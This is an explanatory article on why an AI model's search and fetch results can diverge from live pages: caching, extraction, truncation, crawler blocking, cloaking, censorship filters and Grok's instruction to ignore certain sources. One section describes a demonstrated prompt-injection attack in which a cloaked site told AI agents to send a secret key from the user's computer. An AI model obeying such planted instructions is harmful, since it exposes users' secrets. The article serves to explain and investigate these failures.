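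Anthropic's fetch tool also keeps copies of pages, and the company warns that the text may not match the latest version. Since version `web_fetch_20260309`, programmers can set `use_cache` to false to get a fresh copy. In its code library, Anthropic advises doing this only when the user asks for fresh content or the page changes quickly, so by default a user who doesn't ask can easily get an old page.

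The dates in a tool result don't always show when a copy of a page was saved. Anthropic's fetch results include a `retrieved_at` time, defined only as when the content "was retrieved". For a stored page, that could mean the time of the original visit or the time when the tool took the page from storage. The `page_age` date in Anthropic's search results shows when the website was last updated, not when the copy was saved.

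An old copy of a page can mislead a model, as happened in a case from July 2026. In Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026), an employee of a Japanese IT company describes asking Claude about a new type of table for Slack messages. Claude gave limits of 101 rows and 10,000 characters. ChatGPT gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters, which matched Slack's official documentation. Claude had linked to the correct page, but it kept giving the lower figures even after the employee switched models and had it investigate again.

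The employee concluded that Claude was probably reading a stored copy. This is plausible, because a model making up limits would be less likely to repeat the same two numbers each time, but it remains a guess. The employee didn't report testing with `use_cache` turned off, and found no way to change that setting in the ordinary Claude chat. The employee could also have looked up the page on the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An earlier version with the lower limits would have been strong evidence of a stale copy.

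### Text lost in extraction

A browser displays a page with its layout, menus and interactive parts, while a fetch tool usually gives the model plain text. The software that converts the page to text has to identify the content, and it can leave out parts of the page.

Many websites send a nearly empty page and fill in the rest with JavaScript, code that runs in the browser. Anthropic's fetch tool doesn't support such pages. In one test from Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, the tool fetched a long programming tutorial and returned only the title, a preview notice and a placeholder for a drop-down menu. It missed the instructions for Python, Java and other languages because the page loads them with JavaScript. A user who saw those instructions in a browser might well think someone had removed them from the tool's results.

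A fetch tool can also drop comments and side panels when it extracts a page's main content. OpenClaw's *Web fetch* describes one such tool, used by an open-source AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks. The tool runs each page through Readability, software that tries to keep the main content and remove everything around it. The removed material often includes reader comments and can include a correction in a separate box. Tables may lose their column headings and become a string of numbers, so the model may attach the right figures to the wrong year or country.

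Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, adds another step. According to Mintlify's *Web search*, an unofficial guide, its fetch tool passes the page to a small AI model along with a question, and the main model receives the small model's reply instead of the page. If the reply leaves something out, the main model can't detect the omission, and asking it for a word-for-word copy of the page may not help.

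The simplest check for lost text is to open the page in Firefox and switch to Reader View, which uses the same Readability software. If the passage is missing there too, extraction is a likely explanation. For pages that depend on scripts, a better test is to turn off JavaScript and reload.

### Text cut off at the end

Fetch tools also limit how much of a page they return. Application builders can set a maximum length for Anthropic's tool, which cuts off any text beyond it, except in PDFs. OpenClaw's tool stops at 50,000 characters by default.

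Menus and links use up part of this allowance. Agent Ecosystem Testing found that Anthropic's tool returned a short web page as 25,925 characters of text, with the first heading at character 21,009. The text before that heading, about 81% of the total, was menus, image links and product listings. On a longer page, the share was 97.5%. When the project fetched the short page in Markdown, a plain-text format, it was 6,024 characters long and the first heading came at character 314.

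The project also tried a limit of 5,000 tokens. The tool returned 17,186 characters, stopping in the middle of a web address in the navigation links, before the tutorial began. The project took this length as a sign that the limit is only approximate. Anthropic does describe the limit as approximate, but 17,186 characters is about what one would expect from 5,000 tokens.

When a search tool truncates a page, the model can answer questions about the beginning but not the end. A user can check for this by asking the model for the last twenty words it received and finding them on the live page. If the article continues after that point, the tool probably cut it off. Asking for the words is better than asking for the length, because Agent Ecosystem Testing found that Claude's length estimates varied between runs.

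### A worked example: the missing correction

A newspaper publishes a long investigation at 8:00. At 10:00 it adds a correction near the end and changes the line under the headline to "Updated 10:00". At 11:00 a user asks an assistant whether the newspaper has corrected the article, and the assistant says no. The user sees the correction in a browser and suspects that someone removed it from the assistant's copy.

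A stale copy could cause the difference. Suppose the fetch tool saved the article at 9:30 for an earlier request and returned that copy at 11:00, after the publisher had corrected the article. The model would receive the whole article, but without the correction.

Truncation could also keep a correction from reaching the model. Suppose an article is 48,000 characters long, the correction begins at character 45,000, and the tool has a limit of 10,000 tokens, or about 40,000 characters. The tool fetches the corrected version from the live page at 11:00 but cuts it off before the correction. If menus take up the first 5,000 characters, the model gets only about the first 35,000 characters of the article.

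In an ordinary chat, the user can ask the model to copy the update time under the headline and the last twenty words of the text it received. If the time is old but the text reaches the article's real ending, that suggests a stale copy. If the time matches the live page but the text stops early, that suggests truncation. If the time is old and the text stops early, both may have happened. The user should check the copied words against the live page because the model can get them wrong.

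A programmer can test this more reliably by changing one setting at a time. In Anthropic's fetch tool, `use_cache` controls whether the tool may use a stored copy, and `max_content_tokens` controls the length of the fetched text. The correction should then appear or stay missing as follows:

| Request | Stale copy only | Truncation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | Missing | Missing | Missing |
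| Fresh copy, same length limit | Appears | Missing | Missing |
| Stored copy, higher length limit | Missing | Appears | Missing |
| Fresh copy, higher length limit | Appears | Appears | Appears |

The tool may replace its stored copy at any moment, so the programmer should make all four requests within a few minutes and then repeat the first one. If the correction now appears with the original settings, the stored copy probably changed during the test, and the programmer can't use the results to separate the two causes. Dynamic filtering should be off throughout, because Claude's own program might otherwise drop the correction.

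If the correction is still missing from a fresh copy with a higher limit, the programmer should first check that the new limit covers the whole article. The next thing to check is extraction, since the newspaper may put its corrections in a box that loads by script. The newspaper's website may also have sent the fetch tool a different page from the one it sent the user.

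## Can a website show an AI model a different page?

A website can send different pages to different visitors, and many do. Each request for a page comes from a network address and usually includes a user-agent, a line of text that identifies the visiting program. The website's server can use either to decide whether to send the article, a refusal or something else. Neither the AI company nor the search provider makes that choice, but the user may see only that an article is missing.

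### Separate rules for training, search and user requests

Most website owners start with robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore. The file addresses crawlers by name, and one AI company may run several. The Tow Center's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) names two from OpenAI besides its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot. GPTBot collects training data, and ChatGPT-User opens a page when someone's question calls for it. A newspaper that wants to stay out of training but appear in ChatGPT's search results could write:

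```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. Anyone who read only the first rule might conclude that ChatGPT can't find the newspaper. FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consultancy, counted 39 publishers that fully block GPTBot but only 16 that fully block OAI-SearchBot.

Microsoft's Copilot relies on the same crawler as Bing, so a publisher can't block one without disappearing from the other, according to the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Google gives publishers more choice by offering a separate name, Google-Extended, that lets them refuse Gemini and stay in Google Search.

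Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, so some websites also refuse requests from AI crawlers outright, which researchers call active blocking. A network service often does this for them. Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, moved to block AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). A website may therefore turn away AI crawlers even if its owner has never thought about them. Such services can also miss some crawlers. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found gaps in Cloudflare's earlier, optional AI block.

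### Which news sites block AI crawlers

Reliable news sites are much more likely than unreliable ones to block AI crawlers in robots.txt. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) sorted websites using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets for accuracy and bias. Of 3,179 reputable sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% blocked at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of 493 misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so was 23% in September 2023, according to archived files.

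Reputable and misinformation sites are more similar in how often they actively block crawlers. The researchers requested each site's home page under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI. Among reputable sites, 24.8% refused ClaudeBot and 18.0% refused Anthropic-AI. Among misinformation sites, the figures were 25.6% and 10.2%. Of the sites that refused both crawlers, fewer than half of the reputable ones and only one of the 56 misinformation ones had robots.txt rules against both. A permissive robots.txt file is therefore weak evidence that a model can read the site.

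For *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, the digital PR company BuzzStream checked the 50 most visited news sites in the United States and the 50 most visited in Britain. It found that 79% blocked at least one training crawler and 71% blocked at least one crawler used for search or user requests, according to Search Engine Journal. A site counts towards the 71% if it blocks just one such crawler, so the figure doesn't mean that any one assistant loses access to 71% of the news.

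Blocking is less common on the web as a whole. Zyte, a web-scraping company, checked 11,100 popular sites in 2026 and found that 12.7% had a rule against a named AI crawler. Searches about the news are therefore more likely than most to run into a block.

Publishers complain mainly about money. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs SEO at the Telegraph, said "there's almost no value exchange", according to Press Gazette. Cloudflare figures from mid-2025, cited in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, show that Google's search crawler collected about 14 pages for each reader Google sent to a website. The ratio was 1,700 to one for OpenAI and 73,000 to one for Anthropic.

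Zhao and Berman (2025) report in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* that some publishers stopped blocking AI crawlers in 2024. They estimate that large publishers lost about 7% of their weekly visits within six weeks of blocking the crawlers. For anyone investigating an old search, an archived robots.txt file from the date of the search is more useful than the current one, since the rules may have changed.

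### How blocking can look like political filtering

Publishers' own rules for AI crawlers could make an assistant look politically biased. If it answers a question about an election by citing Fox News, GB News and the Drudge Report but not the New York Times, the user might suspect the AI company of favouring the right. Those three were among the seven of the 50 biggest news sites that allowed all 11 AI crawlers in the count Press Gazette reported, while the Times was blocking all of OpenAI's crawlers when the Tow Center checked in 2024. The other four open sites were The Independent, Politico, the Standard and Substack, so a different question could easily make the same assistant look biased the other way.

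Publishers can also block a crawler at about the same time for the same reason. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that in July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 reputable news sites changed their rules from partly allowing the crawler to blocking it completely. If Perplexity obeyed the new rules, its users would have seen these sites disappear from its results together, which could look as if someone had ordered their removal.

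Reputable sites block AI crawlers more than misinformation sites do. This could have a similar effect, because an assistant that obeys robots.txt loses access to more of the reputable press, but the study didn't test any assistant's answers. It also can't show whether left-wing or right-wing outlets block more, because its reputable group included only sites rated as pro-science, least biased, left-center or right-center.

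A user can start by reading the robots.txt files of the missing sites and the ones that appeared. If the missing sites block the assistant's search crawler and the others allow it, that is enough to explain why they are missing. A site that has similar politics to the missing ones but doesn't block the crawler makes a useful comparison.

### The Tow Center's tests

The Tow Center ran two early tests of whether AI search tools could find news articles. In the first, published in November 2024, it asked ChatGPT to identify the sources of 200 quotations, ten from each of 20 publishers. It chose quotations for which Google or Bing returned the original article in the top three results. ChatGPT's answers were partly or entirely wrong for 153 of the quotations, and it acknowledged difficulty only seven times.

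Blocking can't explain most of these errors. Only 40 quotations came from publishers that blocked ChatGPT's search crawler. Even if ChatGPT got all 40 wrong, at least 113 of its errors were on the 160 quotations from publishers that allowed the crawler. OpenAI called the test atypical and complained that the Tow Center had withheld its data.

Blocking seems to have led ChatGPT to copies of some articles. When asked about a quotation from a New York Times article on an endangered whale species, it cited DMS Retail, a website that had plagiarised the whole text. The copy lacked the original's interactive graphics. In a similar case, a user might think someone had removed material from the newspaper's page, when the assistant had read a different website.

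In February 2025 the Tow Center tested each of eight AI search tools on 200 excerpts from 20 publishers, or 1,600 queries in total. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

Crawler permissions were a poor guide to which articles a tool could identify. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles it should not have been able to read. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from paywalled National Geographic articles, although the magazine blocked its crawlers. The center suspected that Perplexity had ignored the block, but noted that the tool could have learned about the articles from other publications. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot, yet it declined more questions than it answered. Ten publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one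 completely correct answer.

Gemini also declined questions about excerpts that seemed to concern politics, even when the publisher allowed its crawler, and referred users to Google Search. This political restriction came from the AI product, and users could see it.

The second test ran each query only once per tool, and both tests used assistants that their makers have since replaced or changed. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how well an assistant finds news in late 2026.

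### A later test with a different page for each crawler

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*. They created 20 websites about invented people and companies, and gave each visiting crawler its own version of the facts. If a page listed Alice as coming from New York for one crawler and Los Angeles for another, a chatbot's answer would indicate which crawler's copy it had used. The researchers waited two months, then questioned 22 chatbots in March and April 2026 and got usable answers from 18. To reduce the risk of coincidence, they ignored matches based on a single fact.

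Claude gave details that the websites had shown only to Brave's crawler, which fits Willison's earlier finding that Claude's sources matched Brave's results. A newspaper that blocks ClaudeBot but not Brave can therefore still appear in Claude's answers, and if a website gives Brave's crawler a different page, Claude may repeat that version. Grok, Perplexity and Qwen, a chatbot from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave details shown only to Google's crawler. Some chatbots, including Grok and Kimi, also used text that the sites had sent to visitors with ordinary browser names.

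The researchers then took ten of the websites offline and used robots.txt to disallow all crawlers on the other ten. Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned content from both groups over the next two weeks, at least partly from stored copies. The test didn't include websites that had blocked crawlers from the start, for which there might be no stored copy.

### Bot checks and consent pages in place of an article

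A server can return 200, the usual success code, and still send something other than the article. Many programs treat that code as confirmation that they have the page. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested 7,293 pages with a simple program that doesn't run JavaScript. The servers returned code 200 for 60.2% of them, and 20.9% of those responses lacked the main content. They contained bot checks, block notices, consent pages, error messages, or empty layouts that needed JavaScript to fill them.

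An AI model labelled the responses, and a review of a sample suggested that the model had flagged somewhat too many. Only 21 of the 4,560 successful responses were consent pages. Zhang made all the requests from one place, so the numbers could differ elsewhere.

The sample included web addresses that AI systems had cited in a 2023 dataset of expert questions. Bot checks and block notices made up 8.2% of the successful responses from these addresses. Two-thirds of these checks and notices came from Scribd, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer. The last three publish academic research, so an AI model may be more likely to get a bot check when it looks up a scientific study than when it looks up a film.

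Zhang also shows how easily these failures can be mistaken for altered text. He compared the cited pages with passages saved in 2023 to see whether the pages still supported the same claims. When he treated every successful response as the real page, 21.9% of the claims seemed to have lost their support. When he excluded responses without the main content, the figure fell to 5.8%. Of the 274 apparent changes, 217 came from pages such as bot checks and error messages.

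Users who suspect that a website showed the model a different page can ask the model to copy the text it received, then look for phrases such as "verify you are human" or "accept cookies". Programmers can catch many failures automatically. Zhang tested a rule that flags a response if it has fewer than 930 characters, redirects to the home page, or resembles what the site sends for a made-up address. The rule caught 86% of the failures in the reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable pages.

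The page a website returns can also depend on the kind of tool requesting it. An automated browser got a success code for 43.5% of the pages that had refused the simple program, although some of those responses still lacked the article. Two tools from the same AI company could therefore get different pages if one runs a full browser and the other doesn't.

### Paywalls, logins and licences

A subscriber sees all of a paywalled article, but a fetch tool normally doesn't have the subscriber's login, so it may get only the first few paragraphs and an invitation to subscribe. The user can check by opening the article in a private browser window without signing in. If the text stops where the model's copy stops, the paywall is the likely reason.

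A licensing deal can give one assistant text that another can't read. The publisher may supply articles directly, so the AI company doesn't need to crawl the website. OpenAI signed its sixteenth and seventeenth news deals in February 2025, with Schibsted and the Guardian. FT Strategies points out that robots.txt files don't specify these agreements. A newspaper could therefore use robots.txt to block every AI crawler while a licensed assistant reads the paper's articles in full.

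A licence doesn't guarantee that an assistant will find or cite an article correctly. The San Francisco Chronicle allowed OpenAI's search crawler, and its owner, Hearst, had a deal with OpenAI that covered the paper. In the Tow Center's 2025 test, ChatGPT still identified only one of ten Chronicle excerpts, and gave no web address for it. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, but its paid version cited republished copies of the Tribune's articles in three of ten cases.

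### Cloaking aimed at AI visitors

Cloaking means serving different content to different kinds of visitor at the same address. A cloaked page can be mistaken for the real one, whereas a refusal is usually obvious. Cloaking is the website behavior closest to the complaint that someone edited the page before the model saw it. The editor would be the website's owner or someone who had broken into the site.

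Some website owners give AI crawlers nonsense to protect their work. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines several tools for this. Nepenthes traps crawlers in endless linked pages of text that seems plausible phrase by phrase but makes no sense as a whole. Poison Fountain supplies flawed technical writing and code meant to spoil training data. If a website sent the same material to an assistant's fetch tool, the model would receive gibberish from an address where people see the normal page.

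Attackers could use cloaking to give a model hidden instructions. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, demonstrated this on a small internal website for software documentation. Ordinary visitors saw the documentation, while AI agents saw a page with instructions to prove their identity with a secret key from the user's computer. Zychlinski tested the programming tool Cursor with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and reports that the attack succeeded with all three. He built the website himself and doesn't say how many times he tried the attack, so his results show that it is possible but don't measure how often it happens.

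Surveys of the web can easily miss this kind of cloaking. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) looked for hidden instructions in pages saved by Common Crawl, a public archive. A website that shows its instructions only to certain AI agents would have given Common Crawl's crawler a harmless page.

Investigators detect cloaking by requesting the same URL while posing as different kinds of visitor and comparing the responses. They can change the visitor's declared name, its network address and the technical traits that distinguish one browser from another.

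### The two-visitor check

The basic version of this test changes only the declared name. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each page under a neutral name as a control, then under an AI crawler's name, then under the neutral name again. They excluded websites whose two control responses differed, since those sites might have gone down or changed for other reasons.

Anyone with a command line can do something similar using curl, a free program that downloads web pages:

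```
curl -L -A "BROWSER NAME" -D first.txt -o first.html "ADDRESS"
curl -L -A "AI NAME" -D ai.txt -o ai.html "ADDRESS"
curl -L -A "BROWSER NAME" -D second.txt -o second.html "ADDRESS"
```

The words in capitals are placeholders for a browser's full user-agent, the AI visitor's full user-agent and the page's address. Each command saves the page in one file and the server's status codes and redirects in another. The right AI user-agent depends on how the assistant got the page. ChatGPT-User suits a page ChatGPT opened during a conversation, while OAI-SearchBot suits an extract from OpenAI's index.

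A reader can compare the status codes first, then the length of each page and the passage in dispute. Small differences are normal because advertisements and timestamps change with each visit.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Both browser requests get the article; the AI request gets a refusal or different text | The website probably responds to the AI name |
| All three get the same article | The name alone makes no difference |
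| All three get a refusal or a bot check | The website may be blocking curl or the tester's network; open the page in a real browser |
| The two browser requests get different articles or status codes | The page or the server changed during the test; start again |

The main limit of the check is that a website may recognise network addresses as well as names. If a tester sends a request under the name ChatGPT-User from a home connection, a website that checks addresses could refuse it and still admit the real tool, so the test would show a block that doesn't affect ChatGPT. A website might also ignore the name but refuse requests from the data centre that the real tool uses, and the test would miss that block.

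Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing two crawler names for which Anthropic had published no address ranges, so websites were more likely to rely on the name. The check also fails if the assistant's tool gives an ordinary browser name, as some tools did in the test by Seiden and colleagues. In that case, the website's owner may be able to find the tool's visit in the server log and check which page the server sent.

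## Who deliberately removes or alters results, and how was it shown?

Others besides website owners deliberately limit what an AI model can find. Application builders exclude websites, search providers remove pages, governments make companies hide results, and AI developers tell models which sources to disregard. The evidence comes from published settings, repeated experiments, decrypted network traffic and companies' admissions.

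### Domain filters set by builders and administrators

Anthropic publicly documents its domain filters. A builder using Claude's API lists websites under either `allowed_domains` or `blocked_domains`, and a request with both lists returns an error. An entry can cover part of a website, such as `example.com/blog`, so a builder could exclude a newspaper's opinion pages and keep its news reports.

An allowed list usually removes far more results than a blocked list. Suppose a hospital builds an assistant that searches only three medical journals. If a doctor asks about a drug recall announced that morning, the search can't return the regulator's announcement or newspaper reports, even if they are at the top of Google's results. The hospital may have chosen the list to keep out bad medical advice, without thinking about recalls.

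Administrators set domain restrictions on a settings page called the Claude Console. These restrictions are harder to notice than a complete ban on searching. When search is off, an API request that includes the search tool fails with a message that web search is not enabled. When the administrator has only restricted domains, searches still run, and an employee using a chatbot built on the API may not know about the restriction.

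The best evidence of a domain filter is its settings. A programmer can read the list of domains in the request, and an administrator can read the organisation's restrictions in the console. A user of the finished product usually has to ask one of them. Trying the same question on a personal account can give a hint, but the two accounts may differ in other ways.

### Restricted searches in tests of AI models

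People who evaluate AI models also have reasons to remove or alter search results. The answers to a published benchmark (a standard set of test questions) can end up on the web, so an evaluator may block the pages that contain them. In some forecasting tests, a model predicts an event that has already happened, and the evaluator must exclude pages written after it. A safety test may use invented search results, for example to check whether a model obeys instructions hidden in a web page.

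A model in one of these tests could correctly report that its search results were incomplete or artificial. But the changes apply to the test, so a record of a benchmark run is poor evidence about the product people use. The evaluator can show how it changed the results by publishing the list of blocked pages, the cut-off date or the invented results.

### Safe search and legal removals

Search engines remove some results at the request of users, courts and rights holders. Safe-search settings hide sexually explicit pages, and a school or employer can lock these settings on. When Google removes pages because a copyright holder says they infringe, it often puts a notice at the bottom of the results page.

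In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice recognised people's right to ask a search engine to stop showing certain pages in searches for their name. The pages stay in the index and can still appear for other queries. If a model finds a page about a businessman's old bankruptcy when it searches for his company's name but not when it searches for his own, the page may have been delisted for his name, or it may rank better for the company's name.

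A notice on a search engine's results page may not reach an AI model that uses the same index, because a search tool returns only a list of pages and extracts.

### How Citizen Lab measured search censorship in China

China's national firewall usually has to block a whole website or none of it, because encryption hides which page a visitor has requested. Users who try to open a blocked site also see a connection error, so they know something is wrong. Search companies can censor more precisely by hiding pages for some queries and showing them for others, and users may never learn that the pages exist.

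Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, measured search censorship on eight platforms available in China in *Missing Links* (2023). It tested the search engines Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft Bing, along with social media, video, shopping and question-and-answer sites. It found more than 60,000 rules that removed some or all of the results for a query.

The researchers distinguish hard censorship, which removes every result, from soft censorship, which allows only results from approved sources. On search engines, those sources are typically Chinese government websites and state media. Soft censorship is harder to spot because the user still gets a page of results. On platforms that used both methods, the researchers found very little hard censorship of people's names. They suggest that operators prefer soft censorship partly because a user who gets no results might try another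 platform.

An empty results page doesn't prove censorship, since there may be nothing to find. Citizen Lab dealt with this by writing queries that should always return something. For Bing it used this form, with the suspect words in place of TEXT:

```
microsoft | TEXT
```

The vertical bar means "or". The web has countless pages that contain the word "microsoft", so the query should return results whatever TEXT is. If it returns none, the added words have triggered a block. The researchers tested for soft censorship by limiting the search to a website unlikely to be on the approved list:

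```
site:microsoft.com (microsoft | TEXT)
```

If Bing is showing only approved Chinese sources, this query comes back empty even though Microsoft's website is full of matching pages.

The researchers then used a program to find the exact words responsible. It removed part of the text, checked whether the rest was still blocked, and repeated this until it found the shortest combination that triggered the block. Some platforms gave inconsistent answers, and a harmless test query occasionally returned nothing the first time, so the program repeated each test twice more over about three hours before counting the combination as a rule.

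Isolating the words that trigger censorship matters because people can detect real censorship but misunderstand its purpose. In 2022, after Justin Trudeau had a heated public conversation with Xi Jinping, a journalist found that Weibo, a Chinese social media site, was censoring the English word "potato". Weibo censored the word because it contains "pot", but the censorship seemed to be about Trudeau, because one of his Chinese nicknames means "little potato". Weibo also limited results for the Polish violinist Henryk Wieniawski. The Chinese version of his surname contains the characters for "Winnie", as in Winnie the Pooh, a common way of mocking Xi.

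Citizen Lab tested the names of 18,863 notable people from Wikipedia to see how widely the rules applied. At least one platform censored 1,054 of them, and 449 of those names received only soft censorship. Weibo censored 474 names, Sogou 282, Baidu 219 and Bing 189. Most of the censorship was political, though many names were caught by accident, as Wieniawski's was. In a separate test of about 506,000 keywords from other Chinese censorship lists, the researchers found 60,774 combinations that triggered censorship.

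A company with fewer censorship rules can still censor more searches. Baidu had 559 soft-censorship rules containing the character for Xi's surname, many of them aimed at puns and insults. Bing had one, which covered every query containing that character. That rule affected more searches than all of Baidu's rules about him, and it also limited results for an actress called Xi Xue. Citizen Lab found that Bing's political rules were broader than Baidu's and affected more results. Microsoft told Fox News that it was looking into the conclusion but had "not yet been able to fully analyze the findings".

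Weibo displayed a notice when it blocked a search completely, while Bilibili, a video site, returned an error code that ordinary users couldn't see. Such notices can disappear. In 2014, a researcher found 693 keywords that Weibo censored with an explicit notice. Months later, searches for most of them no longer showed the notice but still returned no results. He thought Weibo might have moved to more covert censorship, or might have stopped blocking the searches while still deleting the posts.

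Citizen Lab tested Bing through a Chinese internet connection, so these findings don't show that ChatGPT or Copilot receives censored results from Bing in other countries. It used the Canadian version for comparison because it knew of no Chinese political censorship in the search results there. But its 2022 study of Bing's search suggestions found that some Chinese political censorship affected users in North America. A user outside China who suspects the same of Bing's results could try the test queries above, although Bing may have changed since 2023.

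### What five Chinese assistants blocked when they searched

Chinese rules for generative AI services require them to "uphold the core socialist values" and avoid generating illegal content. Training alone can't guarantee compliance, because models sometimes fail to refuse and can produce forbidden statements in reply to harmless questions. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) looked for the filters that companies add around their models.

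Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they tested five assistants with web search turned on. With the help of three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 queries. They sent each query five times, in a new chat each time.

The researchers used a program to type the questions into the assistants' websites and save the answers shown on the screen. At the same time, they decrypted the traffic between their browser and the company's server, so they could see if the server sent something that the screen didn't show. When they asked Qwen, Alibaba's assistant, who the leader of China was, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed a warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content".

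All five assistants blocked some questions as soon as they arrived, and some answers during or after generation. Three also blocked at the search stage:

| Assistant | Queries blocked at least once, out of 240 | Blocking at the search stage | Average number of links returned per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 38 times before sending results, 69 times after | 23.6 |
| Kimi | 117 | 121 times after sending results | 27 |
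| DeepSeek | 88 | Occasionally, after sending results | 18 |
| Qwen | 62 | None found | 5.2 |
| Doubao | 14 | None found | 6 |

Kimi comes closest to the popular idea of someone deleting search results. Its server sent the links to the user's browser, then sent an instruction to remove them and an error message from a content filter, and the user got no answer. This differs from Prajna's claim that something edited Gemini's search results before the model received them. The traffic doesn't show whether Kimi's model had already read the pages when the filter acted.

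The traffic also cannot show whether a search provider had left out other pages earlier. The links did include some foreign and critical sources. Of the 33 domains that appeared most often across the five assistants, seven were inaccessible in mainland China, including those of Wikipedia, the New York Times and China Digital Times. Searches that returned these domains were not especially likely to be blocked immediately afterwards, but DeepSeek often blocked the answer after it had started generating it.

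The source lists also had a commercial slant. Baidu-Chat returned a link to a Baidu page 45% of the time, and 22% of Doubao's results came from Toutiao, a news platform that, like Doubao, is owned by ByteDance. A company that favours its own pages pushes others off the list, even if it has no political motive.

DeepSeek seemed to block more often when it searched. Excluding questions it blocked on arrival, it answered 22.4% of those for which it completed a search and 88.3% of those for which it skipped the search. The search results may have introduced forbidden material into the answers. However, DeepSeek chose when to search, so it may have searched more often on the most sensitive questions. Qwen and Baidu-Chat, by contrast, answered more often when they completed a search.

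The study gives good evidence that separate filters did the blocking. DeepSeek's traffic contained a `content_filter` label, even though some of its blocks looked like ordinary refusals on screen. Every question blocked on arrival or just before the search contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter by itself. When the researchers changed those words slightly, the question got through. They eventually got past the filters for every question blocked on arrival and every blocked answer.

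The chatbots blocked questions much more consistently than answers. Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions in all five runs, including "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" when asked in Chinese. But of the 349 queries that had an answer blocked, only 29 had it blocked every time, probably because the model words its answer differently each time and may not use a forbidden term. A user who asks only once could easily miss the answer filter.

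The assistants differed in how clearly they indicated that an answer had been withheld. Qwen displayed a security warning, and Doubao suggested changing the subject. Baidu-Chat sometimes received a complete answer from its server but showed only the first word or two, with no explanation. The same questions produced this result repeatedly, although a user might reasonably take it for a technical fault.

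In February 2025 the researchers had also tried the assistants from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the same kinds of blocking, so these filters were not limited to users in China. The percentages describe the assistants only at the time of testing. All five companies changed their services during 2025, before the study came out.

### Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources

In February 2025, several users of X noticed a new line in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The line was an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). xAI had just released Grok 3, which Musk promoted as "maximally truth-seeking". Users had been sharing Grok's answers that named Musk as a leading source of misinformation.

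TechCrunch reproduced the effect once, according to *Grok 3 Briefly Censored Mentions of Trump and Musk, xAI Reverses Change*. When asked in its "Think" setting who spread the most misinformation, Grok did not name Trump or Musk, though it listed other public figures. By the morning of Sunday 23 February, it was naming Trump again. One attempt would be weak evidence by itself, because Grok's answers to such questions vary.

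The company's admission is much stronger evidence. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction and said that a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had added it without asking anyone. He also said that Musk had not been involved. xAI removed the instruction after users complained. It is therefore well established that the instruction existed, but the explanation of how it got there depends on xAI's word.

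xAI hadn't announced the instruction, but Babuschkin presented its discovery as a success for openness. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," he wrote, in a post quoted by Windows Central. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out that the same prompt told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this was only meant to stop Grok from including the prompt in its answers by accident.

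An instruction to ignore a source doesn't remove it from the search results, although The Decoder also described Grok's results as "censored". Suppose the search tool returns ten pages, and three report that Musk spreads misinformation. Under the Grok instruction, all ten could still enter the context window, and the model would be expected to answer from the other seven. A record of the tool result would show all ten pages intact. If a search provider had removed the three pages, the record would show only seven, or ten with three replacements.

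An instruction to ignore sources is part of the text the model receives, so the model may disobey it, and a user may be able to get the model to repeat it. But a model can also invent a system prompt, which is why confirmation from the company matters so much in the Grok case. If results are removed before they reach the model, it has no such instruction to repeat or disobey. Either way, the answer may leave out the critical sources without explaining why.

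A later change in Grok's answers is harder to interpret. On 13 April 2025, The Decoder reported that Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk or Trump when asked who spread the most misinformation on X, and instead replied that the question was difficult to settle. The answer stayed the same when the reporter rephrased the question, and The Decoder took this as a sign of deliberate modification. That may be right, but The Decoder cited no new instruction, only a change in behaviour, which could have come from retraining, a general rule about controversial people or different search results.

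### Did Google and Meta hide the attempt on Trump's life?

On 13 July 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. About two weeks later, Musk and other prominent X users accused Google of suppressing searches about the shooting and about Trump. Others complained that Meta AI wouldn't discuss the attack or called it fictional. Trump told his supporters to "go after Meta and Google".

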